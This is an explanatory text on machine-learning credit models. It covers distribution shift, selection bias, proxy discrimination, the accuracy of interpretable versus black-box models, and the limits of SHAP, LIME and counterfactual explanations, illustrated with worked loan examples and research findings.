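A distribution shift is a change in the world that makes new cases differ from the ones the model learned from. Some shifts do little harm. For example, if the share of applicants with both warning signs rose from 16% to 40%, the lender would refuse more people, but its prediction for each kind of applicant could still be right.

A change in how applicants behave is more dangerous. Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 8% to 14% among people with high card use only. The model still predicts 8% and recommends lending. These loans used to earn £20 each on average and now lose £40, and this group makes up 64% of applicants. The lender may not notice for a year or more, because borrowers take time to default. Until then, the model's track record will still reflect how borrowers repaid before the recession.

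Smart and colleagues advise anyone who relies on a model's past accuracy to keep checking that the model still fits the population it serves. They give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This is normally reliable, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

### Zillow's house purchases

In 2018 the American property website Zillow, which already published automated estimates of home values, began buying houses to renovate and resell within months. To make a profit, it had to forecast prices several months ahead, and in 2021 the business ran into trouble.

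House prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. When price growth slowed, it found that it had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for. In November 2021, it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, mostly on houses it had not yet taken over.

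Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told shareholders that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. He did not blame the failure on a model that nobody could explain, and a readable formula fitted to the same rising market could have produced the same forecasting errors.

The company's decisions also contributed to the loss. In October, it had stopped signing new contracts to buy houses because it lacked the workers to renovate those it already had, and each delay exposed it to price changes for longer. According to press reports, managers trying to buy more houses had raised offers above the amounts the pricing models produced, and shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. Zillow's published results don't show how much of the loss came from bad forecasts, slow renovations or generous offers.

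A test on past sales may also hide a problem for a business like this, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose its valuations are right on average, but half are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners are more likely to accept the high offers, so the company mostly buys houses it has overvalued. These differ from the houses in the test, even if the market hasn't changed.

Outcome data usually show that conditions have changed only after the firm has lost money, but knowing why a model works can show in advance which changes would break it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the Ariane 5 rocket, lost about 37 seconds after launch, as an example of a serious computing error. The rocket's guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but it stored horizontal velocity in a space too small for the faster Ariane 5. Another hundred successful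 Ariane 4 flights would have given no warning of this, but an engineer who knew that the software worked only below a certain velocity would have had a reason to check.

Similarly, a lender that knew its 20% default rate came from one careless broker would expect the rate to fall once it stopped using that broker.

### A target that leaves something out

A model can do what a firm asked and still harm the business. Suppose a bank replaces its fraud rules with a model and judges the model by how much fraud it stops. The average fraudulent payment is £200. When the bank blocks a customer's genuine payment, there is a one in twenty chance that the customer will leave, which would cost the bank £300. The table gives the results for a month.

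| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent payments among them | 400 | 600 |
| Fraud prevented | £80,000 | £120,000 |
| Genuine payments blocked | 600 | 4,400 |
| Customers who leave | 30 | 220 |
| Cost of losing them | £9,000 | £66,000 |
| Net benefit | £71,000 | £54,000 |

The model stops 50% more fraud but leaves the bank £17,000 a month worse off. The fraud team sees an excellent track record, while the losses appear months later in another department's figures.

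A firm may also make a bad decision by relying on a model that predicts outcomes correctly. Suppose a lender phones certain struggling borrowers early and offers them easier terms, and as a result few default. A model trained on these records will rate such borrowers as low risk. If the lender therefore stops calling them, more will default. Researchers found a similar pattern in hospital records. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

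Average accuracy can also leave out how serious mistakes are. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that a few serious errors can make a process unreliable even if they barely affect its success rate. Durán illustrates this with a face recognition program that is almost always right but identifies an innocent person as the suspect in a crime. He considers the objection a real challenge to reliabilism, but replies that such errors occur when one of the checks supporting the program's reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. A bank can give costly errors more weight, as the lender does by counting a default as a £900 loss, but only if it has anticipated them.

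In the fraud example, more data on how much fraud the new model stops would not help the bank, because the model would keep stopping more than the old rules. If staff learned that it was blocking payments mainly because they came from abroad, they might think of customers on holiday and check how many were leaving the bank. The bank could also find the problem without an explanation by measuring the profit from each customer, ideally with customers randomly assigned to the old rules or the new model. Here, an explanation is mainly useful for suggesting what else to measure.

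### The applicants nobody lent to

When a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its records therefore show the borrowers who defaulted, but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

The one-question trees from the loan example overestimate the risk for people with only a short history (12.4% instead of 6%), so the lender refuses them along with the applicants who have both signs. It lends to the other two groups, who make up 8,000 of every 10,000 applicants. The model predicts that 576 of them (7.2%) will default, and 576 do. Its record therefore looks perfect on the loans the lender can check, even though the refused applicants with only a short history would have earned the lender £40 each on average.

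Overrides don't necessarily fill the gap. Suppose officers lend to 50 applicants with both signs because they know something reassuring about them that isn't in the data, and only four default. A model trained on these loans would estimate the default rate for all such applicants at 8%, when the true rate is 20%, and would advise lending to all of them.

The most dependable remedy is to lend to a random selection of applicants whom the model would refuse. In the example, the lender would expect to lose £24 on each loan to someone with only a short history, or £7,200 on 300 loans. It would actually earn about £12,000 and discover its mistake. The same experiment with applicants who have both signs would cost about £30,000 and confirm that the model was right. The lender has to risk money on both experiments without knowing which one will reveal an error. A payment company can similarly let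 through a small random share of the payments it would normally block.

Lenders also have cheaper options. They can ask a credit reference agency how refused applicants did with other lenders, but this leaves out anyone whom every lender refused, and the other loans may have had different terms. They can estimate the missing outcomes statistically, usually by assuming that refused applicants behave like accepted applicants with similar data, but they can't test this assumption using only the loans they made. If applications reach loan officers at random, the extra loans that more lenient officers make give some evidence about borderline applicants, but not about those whom every officer would refuse.

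The lender would never discover its mistake by collecting more repayment data from accepted customers. An analyst might notice that the trees add the same amount of risk for a short history to everyone, and suspect that this is wrong for people with low card use because the lender had few such borrowers. The lender would then know where to run its experiment, but it would still have to make the loans to find out whether she was right.

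### Traits the model was never given

Firms are not allowed to use some patterns that predict well. Many countries, for example, forbid lenders to base decisions on race, even if race helps to predict default. Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can reconstruct it from proxies, which are inputs correlated with race.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, 2,000 from group A and 8,000 from group B. Group A defaulted 14% of the time and group B 6%, because the lender used to charge group A higher interest, which made the loans harder to repay. The model's data omits each borrower's group but includes three facts: whether the borrower lives in certain postcodes, is paid weekly, and uses a particular money transfer service. Each is true of 70% of group A and 20% of group B. Within each group, the three facts are independent of one another and of default.

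| Facts that apply | Group A | Group B | Share in group A | Predicted default | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 4,096 | 1% | 6.1% | Lend |
| One | 378 | 3,072 | 11% | 6.9% | Lend |
| Two | 882 | 768 | 53% | 10.3% | Refuse |
| All three | 686 | 64 | 91% | 13.3% | Refuse |

Each of these facts alone is a poor guide to a borrower's group. Fewer than half of the people in the postcodes belong to group A, for example, but 91% of the people to whom all three facts apply do. The model has no category for the groups and only selects combinations of facts that predict default. Because default depends on the group, the best combination in effect estimates group membership.

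With the same 10% limit as before, the lender would refuse 78% of group A and 10% of group B. Deleting the postcode would reduce the difference but not remove it, because the model would still refuse 49% of group A and 4% of group B using the other two facts. A real model with 300 inputs may have dozens of facts to use in place of the postcode.

More repayment data would only make this model look better, because its predicted default rate is correct in every row. To find the problem, the lender would need to know which group each borrower belongs to, which it may not record. With that information, it could see that the three facts don't predict default within either group. If weekly pay did predict default within both groups, perhaps because weekly-paid jobs were less secure, the lender would have a better case for using it. The predictions could be equally accurate in both situations, so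 the lender would have to know why the pattern existed to tell them apart.

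## Models a person can read, and what they cost in accuracy

The lender in the last example needed to know which facts its model used and why they predicted default. With an interpretable model, a person can at least see which facts it uses. Researchers have argued for years about whether such models predict worse than black boxes.

### Scorecards, curves and one-way constraints

A scorecard gives fixed points for each answer, so it has to cut a quantity such as income into bands. Someone who earns £29,999 may get fewer points than someone who earns £30,001. An additive model uses a curve for each input instead, and adds up their heights:

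risk = base + f₁(income) + f₂(card use) + f₃(length of history) + …

Staff can print the curves and might see, for example, that risk hardly changes until a customer has used 60% of their card limit, and then climbs. The height of the curve at an applicant's value is exactly what that input added to the score.

Newer additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs. A common one, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds small trees on one input at a time, in rotation, so that the trees for each input add up to a single curve. It then adds a small table for each of the pairs that improve the predictions most.

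In the loan example, the separate effects of high card use and a short history predict 10% for an applicant with both, while the full model predicts 20%. Adding a term of 10 percentage points for applicants with both makes the two predictions equal.

| Applicant | Base | High card use | Short history | Both together | Predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 4 | | | | 4% |
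| High card use only | 4 | +4 | | | 8% |
| Short history only | 4 | | +2 | | 6% |
| Both | 4 | +4 | +2 | +10 | 20% |

The table now has a separate column for the part that surprised the loan officer, although it doesn't explain why these borrowers default. If the lender left out the extra term, the software would adjust the other effects to compensate and end up with the same estimates as the one-question trees.

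A lighter restriction leaves the model complex but forces its score to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, the predicted risk may never fall as debt rises. While building each tree, the software rejects any question that would break the rule. This prevents some odd results, such as a higher predicted risk at an income of £90,000 than at £80,000 because a few high earners happened to default. But staff learn only the direction of an effect. The four-row table already satisfies such a rule for both signs, so the officer would not have learned of the jump to 20% from the rule.

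In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much these constraints reduced the accuracy of three brands of boosted trees on five public credit datasets. The AUC, the ranking measure used in the footprint study, fell by between about zero and 2.9%. On more than a million loans from the website Lending Club, with three of eight inputs constrained, it fell by 0.1% on average. The loss was largest for a much smaller set of Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 inputs. There the AUC fell by 2.4% on average, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9%.

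### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm someone. Rudin bases this on several premises that critics can dispute separately.

Interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income and missed payments. They can even improve accuracy, because analysts who understand a model notice errors in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data, while correcting and reworking the data brought significant improvements. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which a black box reached an AUC of 91.7% and an additive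 model reached 90.0%. The paper describes this difference as a real loss of accuracy.

Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, the lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, however, argues that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and reveals almost as much as an interpretable model would. The paper proves that when inputs are independent, one standard method produces the best possible additive summary of a model.

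Even the best summary of a model may be inaccurate. The two signs in the loan example are independent, so the best additive summary of the full model is the set of estimates from the one-question trees. That summary gives 12.4% for people whose only sign is a short history, while the full model gives 6%.

Another premise is that people often have to combine a score with facts the model lacks. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. With the additive loan model, an officer who learns that an applicant repaid loans abroad for twenty years can cross out the 2 points for a short history and the 10 for the combination. That leaves 8%, so she can lend. She could get the same answer by rerunning a black box with a longer history,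 but only if she knew to try it.

Finally, complicated models give staff more chances to make mistakes when they require long forms. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A scorecard with 130 lines would have the same problem, and a bank that collects its data automatically would largely avoid it.

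Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks may require a black box but had not come across such a task. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, but a company would struggle to charge for them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. A lender can accept that criticism and still doubt that every attempt will succeed.

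### Accuracy on credit data

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Logistic regression, the usual basis for a scorecard, had an average AUC of 71.5%. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, reached 75.0%. The best result, 76.4%, came from TabPFN-3, a neural network its makers had already trained on many artificial tables. A lender gives such a model its past loans and new applications together, and gets predictions without training it further.

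The 3.5-point gap between logistic regression and boosted trees is consistent with older evidence. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison in which combinations of many models gained 3 to 5 points. This counts against Rudin's claim that logistic regression usually does as well. But Rudin was describing data that analysts had prepared carefully, while the 2026 comparison used data prepared mostly by standard automatic steps.

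Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM, but *TabArena* (2025), a public comparison of methods for tabular data, tested one on four credit datasets. In the table below, the linear model gives each input a fixed weight, as a basic scorecard does, and TabICL is a pretrained model. All figures are AUCs, measured after tuning every model except TabICL.

| Dataset | Records | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | TabICL |
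|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 84.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 74.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
| Home-equity credit lines | 10,459 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 78.0% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 79.0% |

On the two largest datasets, the EBM closed more than 90% of the gap between the linear model and CatBoost. On the German data it trailed CatBoost by 1.3 points, but with only 1,000 records, that difference is uncertain by about two points either way. Most of the linear model's shortfall on the larger datasets therefore came from treating effects as straight lines and leaving out combinations of variables, which a readable model can correct.

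Results outside lending are similar on average. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found an EBM within 0.2 points of the best boosted trees across 24 real datasets. The gap can be much larger on individual tasks. When *TabArena* tested predictions of whether drivers would accept a shop's or restaurant's coupon, the tuned EBM scored 80.7% and CatBoost 84.3%. A retailer making that prediction would have a stronger case for using the black box.

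Very short scorecards can lose more accuracy than additive models do. On census income data, *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) reports 88.1% for a scorecard with small whole-number points, 89.1% for logistic regression and 89.4% for boosted trees.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. A lender with a 10% limit also needs accurate probabilities. TabPFN-3, the most accurate model, underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets that Baesens and colleagues used, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. The lender can correct such a bias with a separate adjustment, but it has to check for it first.

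Additive models may also handle some kinds of distribution shift better. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a block of similar cases from the training data in each of 40 datasets, then tested models on the missing block. An additive model with pair terms lost less accuracy than LightGBM, another boosted-tree model. The relationship between inputs and outcomes stayed the same in these tests, though, so they provide little evidence about how the models would perform in a recession that makes the same borrowers riskier.

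### What the gap is worth in loans

Baesens and colleagues also report what share of defaulters each model caught and what share of the people it flagged actually defaulted. For 10,000 applicants at the study's average default rate of 22.1%, those figures give the following results.

| | Logistic regression | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 3,805 | 3,284 |
| Would have defaulted | 1,433 | 1,448 |
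| Would have repaid | 2,372 | 1,836 |

With CatBoost, the lender refuses 536 fewer good customers and 15 more defaulters. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £300, the lender makes about £58,000 more, or £5.80 per applicant. This is a rough estimate because it combines averages from very different datasets.

The less accurate model also hurts applicants, because it turns away 536 more people who would have repaid. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may also come to accept less explainability in return for better performance. But the £58,000 is the cost of choosing logistic regression. If an EBM closed nine-tenths of the profit gap, as it did with the AUC gap on the larger datasets, choosing a readable model would cost the lender about £6,000.

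A lender can use its own records to measure how much accuracy it loses by using a model people can read. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and moving to more complex ones step by step, to see how much accuracy each step adds.

### Many models that fit equally well

Lenders can rarely identify a single best model from past loans, because different inputs often carry much the same information. Missed phone bills and low savings, for example, may both show that a customer is short of money. The data is also limited. The lender's 20% estimate for borrowers with both signs comes from 1,600 loans and has a standard error of one percentage point, so the lender can't tell from its records whether 20% or 21% is right.

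When many models are equally accurate, researchers call it "model multiplicity". According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), unless a model is as accurate as possible, another model exists that has similar accuracy but makes different predictions for some people.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 from group A and 8,000 from group B, and enough money for 9,000 loans. One model bases its refusals on missed phone bills and another on low savings.

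| | Phone-bill model | Savings model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would have defaulted | 200 | 200 |
| Refused from group A | 500 (25% of the group) | 250 (12.5%) |
| Refused from group B | 500 (6.3%) | 750 (9.4%) |

The lender earns the same with either model, but it refuses half as many people from group A when it uses the savings model. For the same reason, it may be possible to use a readable model without losing accuracy. If many models fit the data equally well, one of them may be simple, though this isn't guaranteed.

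Suppose that both models refuse the same 400 people, and each refuses another 600 whom the other would accept. The choice of model then decides the outcome for 1,200 applicants. If everyone refused by either model has the same 20% risk, a model that used both facts would not help, because it would still have to pick 1,000 people out of 1,600. The lender can truthfully tell a woman refused by the phone-bill model that her missed bills counted against her, but not that she was a worse risk than everyone it accepted. It could draw lots among the 1,600 or ask an officer to find out more about them, but explaining the model better would not make the choice less arbitrary.

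The existence of alternatives has mattered in US discrimination cases. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a policy can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others, even without intent to discriminate. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a lender can defend a credit model by showing that it predicts default reasonably well, but the person suing can then point to another model that would serve the lender equally well and do less harm to the group.

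*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* says a firm can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. Searches usually adjust one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types as well. It also discusses proposals to limit the time and money firms must spend searching, because the number of possible models is vast.

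These searches can overfit, as a trader's backtests can, so the lender needs to check the gap between the groups on applicants whose data the search didn't use.

### Simple forms that nobody can read

Nobody can keep a 300-line scorecard in mind, even though a clerk could check any applicant's total with simple arithmetic. If an applicant falls 40 points short, he may have lost half a point on each of 80 lines, which gives an officer little to discuss with him. An EBM with 300 inputs has 300 curves, plus its tables for pairs of inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". Lenders can drop the inputs that matter least and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

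Overlapping inputs can make even a short model misleading. Suppose that missed payments and exceeding a card limit nearly always occur together, and together raise the risk by six points. The software could give three points to each, or nine to exceeding the limit and minus three to missed payments. The predictions would be almost identical, but in the second version missing a payment appears to make a borrower safer. A one-way constraint would rule out that version, but would still allow the software to give all six points to one input and none to the other.

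The inputs may also mean nothing to a reader. When a dataset had more than 99 inputs, Baesens and colleagues compressed them into at most 99 "principal components", each a weighted mixture of the original inputs. Logistic regression on these components still adds up weighted numbers, but a loan officer who learns that component 14 raised an applicant's risk can't tell what about the applicant raised it. A scorecard built on the payment embeddings that companies such as Stripe use would have the same problem.

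## Explanations computed after the recommendation

A lender that wants to keep its black-box model can run a second program to explain each recommendation. These programs usually feed altered applications into the model and record how the prediction changes. One common method, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the prediction. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the black-box model's predictions for applications similar to a single applicant's. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

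### Dividing the prediction among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The software starts from a comparison case and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, noting how far each switch moves the prediction. The order affects the result, so it averages over every order. For input i out of M inputs, the formula is:

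φᵢ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in it. v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two inputs can be arranged in two orders. The table compares the refused applicant in the loan example, who has both warning signs and a prediction of 20%, with an applicant who has neither and a prediction of 4%.

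| Order of switching | Card use adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 4 (from 4% to 8%) | 12 (from 8% to 20%) |
| Short history first | 14 (from 6% to 20%) | 2 (from 4% to 6%) |
| Average | 9 | 7 |

The two values add up to the 16-point difference between the applicants. Ten of those points arise only when both signs are present, and SHAP gives half of them to each sign.

A lender could instead compare him with the average applicant, whose predicted risk is 9.2%. If the software is given only his high card use, the average prediction is 10.4%. If it is given only his short history, the average is 17.2%. Card use therefore adds 1.2 points when it is added first and 2.8 when it is added last, an average of 2.0. A short history adds 8.0 or 9.6, an average of 8.8. Card use adds little here because 80% of applicants also have high card use.

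| Compared with | Their prediction | Card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither sign | 4% | 9 | 7 |
| The average applicant | 9.2% | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| An approved applicant with high card use only | 8% | 0 | 12 |
| An approved applicant with a short history only | 6% | 14 | 0 |

The main reason for the refusal changes from row to row, though the model and the applicant stay the same. Every row is correct, because each answers a different question. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends treating Shapley values as contrasts of this kind and choosing the comparison to suit the question.

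Explanations for customers often omit the comparison they are based on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce a sample statement from the international body of insurance supervisors, which attributes 40% of a premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. A customer can't tell from this whom the insurer compared her with, yet the percentages depend on that comparison. In the loan example, card use accounts for 56% of the difference from an applicant with neither sign, but only 19% of the difference from the average applicant.

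Lenders face the same choice when they use Shapley values to select reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs a procedure that compares the applicant with one approved profile. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages over several approved applicants, which in the loan example would give 2.4 points for card use and 10.5 for a short history. It warns that the numbers can add up exactly even if the lender chose an unsuitable comparison.

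Both procedures also group related inputs, which loses some detail. If a group covering card borrowing has a high value, the cause could be heavy use of the limit, a large balance or a low limit. The lender also can't get the group's value by adding up the values of the separate inputs, because the two calculations generally give different results.

### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

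Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The software generates cases that resemble the applicant, gets the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to those predictions. Usually this is a weighted sum like a basic scorecard. The software chooses the simple model g that minimises:

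sum over cases z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, π(z) gives more weight to cases closer to the applicant, and Ω penalizes complexity to keep the explanation short.

In the loan example, LIME could use all four kinds of applicant. Suppose the refused applicant's own case has weight 1, each case that differs from it in one answer has weight w, and the case that differs in both answers has weight w². With no penalty for complexity, the results depend on w.

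| w | Card use | Short history | Simple model's prediction for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 19.9% |

With a small w, the simple model matches the black box closely near the applicant. Its two effects total 24 points, but removing both signs would lower the real prediction by only 16. Each effect describes what would happen if he changed only that answer, so the 10 points for the combination are counted twice.

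LIME's reasons describe a simple model that approximates the black box, so an analyst has to check how well the two match, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* points out. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular set of weights makes LIME produce Shapley values. In their view, the usual weights are chosen by rule of thumb.

### The smallest change that would help

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people which differences in their case would have changed the decision. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the usual definition. For an applicant x, the software finds the closest case x′ that the model would approve, as measured by a distance d(x, x′).

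The refused applicant in the loan example has two counterfactuals at the same distance, because each changes one answer. Lower card use would reduce his predicted risk to 6%, and a longer history would reduce it to 8%. Either would get him approved, since the lender's limit is 10%. The formula ranks them equally, but he may be able to pay down a card within months, while a longer record takes years.

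Real models offer far more counterfactuals to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data when they used a common type of black box. The data describe each applicant by 20 inputs.

A lender can check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model. Counterfactuals may also suit customers better than a list of the factors that influenced the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a customer that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

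A counterfactual explanation may tell an applicant that lower card use would have changed the decision, but she still has to work out how to lower it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites the argument that counterfactuals tell people what to achieve but not how, and that useful advice requires knowledge of cause and effect. If the applicant pays off her card with a new loan, for instance, her card use falls but another input may get worse.

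The model may also change before he applies again. Suppose he waits until his history is no longer short, but in the meantime a recession raises the default rate among people whose only risk factor is high card use to 14%. The lender will refuse him again once it retrains its model on the new defaults.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction, which can make them look more reliable than they are. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), all 3,240 SHAP explanations added up correctly, almost to the limit of the computer's precision. The paper notes that the method guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the explanations are stable.

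Two models can behave very differently and still have the same Shapley values. Suppose a second lender's model simply adds 9 points for high card use and 7 for a short history.

| Applicant | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | 4% | 4% |
| High card use only | 8% | 13% |
| Short history only | 6% | 11% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| Shapley value of card use | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley value of short history | 7 | 7 |

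An applicant with both signs gets the same prediction and explanation from each lender (the table compares him with someone who has neither). But fixing either problem would get him the loan at the first lender, while he would have to fix both at the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for a class of methods that includes SHAP. When the model can be complex enough, using an input's share of the prediction to work out whether a higher value would raise or lower the risk may be no better than guessing.

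An input can even get a value of zero when changing it would reverse the decision. Suppose a third lender's model predicts a risk of 8% for people with neither high card use nor a short history, 2% for those with only high card use, 9% for those with only a short history and 15% for those with both. High card use lowers the risk by 6 points for people with a long history and raises it by 6 points for people with a short one, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet an applicant with both could get under the 10% limit by using his card less. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant inputs and nonzero for irrelevant ones. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are among real credit models.

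*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against these explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning. A lender doesn't need Shapley values to answer a simple question, such as how much lower an applicant's estimated risk would be with low card use, because it can rerun the model with that input changed.

Experiments have produced mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested how faithful explanations were across many models that fitted the same data about equally well. The explanation methods SHAP and LIME each had a violation rate of 6% on California house prices, but on wine quality the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. A good result on one dataset therefore gives a lender little reason to expect the same on its own data.

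Tests of an explanation's fidelity to the model may be unreliable. A popular test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction worsens. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) used tests of this type. For a neural network explained by LIME, the fidelity score fell from 0.98 with three inputs removed to 0.73 with 82 removed. For XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, the score stayed at about 0.62 throughout with both SHAP and LIME. A flat score could mean that the explanations ranked the inputs badly or that the test couldn't detect a good ranking. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* warns that removal tests have severe limitations.

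People also can't judge an explanation by how it looks. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. In the example they show, the SHAP explanations for the two classifiers are hard to tell apart.

### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, showed that explanations often differ between nearly identical cases with nearly the same prediction. An officer would expect similar reasons for two such applicants. In one test, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The model's confidence in the right breed went from 73.08% to 73.07%, but the explanation, a map of the pixels that mattered, changed markedly. That map came from a method for neural networks rather than from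 SHAP or LIME. In a separate test on simple artificial data, SHAP and LIME explanations were stable for a linear model but varied considerably between neighbouring cases for a neural network.

LIME generates new random cases each time it runs, which adds another source of instability. An officer who runs it twice on the same applicant can get different reasons, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) explains. Generating more cases reduces this variation.

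Several recent tests on lending data found that SHAP and LIME explanations can be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) used both methods to explain a neural network's predictions on a bank dataset and on applications for home-equity credit lines. Both averaged below 0.50, which the paper classes as highly unstable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found that LIME's stability varied with the type of model. On the German Credit data, LIME scored 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many separate trees, but only 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.64 for LightGBM. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that SHAP's consistency in a credit card default model depended on how important the variable was, so a single stability score for the whole model could mislead a bank.

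Findings differ on which explanation method is more stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP generally ranked inputs more stably than LIME, while *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable of six methods on the German Credit dataset. The two papers used different measures of stability, so a bank would need to decide which kind of stability it cares about before choosing a tool.

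A lender might record age in years or in bands such as 30 to 39, and *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that banding can make a value look more or less important. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* measured this effect on a common scale and found that banding typically changed SHAP's values by 0.020 and LIME's by 0.007, though LIME's changes were often no bigger than its random variation.

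An unstable explanation sometimes accurately reflects an unstable model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values must add up to the prediction, so they can be stable only if the model is. If predicted risk jumps at a certain income, as it can in a scorecard with income bands, the explanations for people just above and just below that income should differ. A smoother explanation would hide a fault in the model. Analysts should worry more when the explanation changes but the prediction hardly does.

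### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

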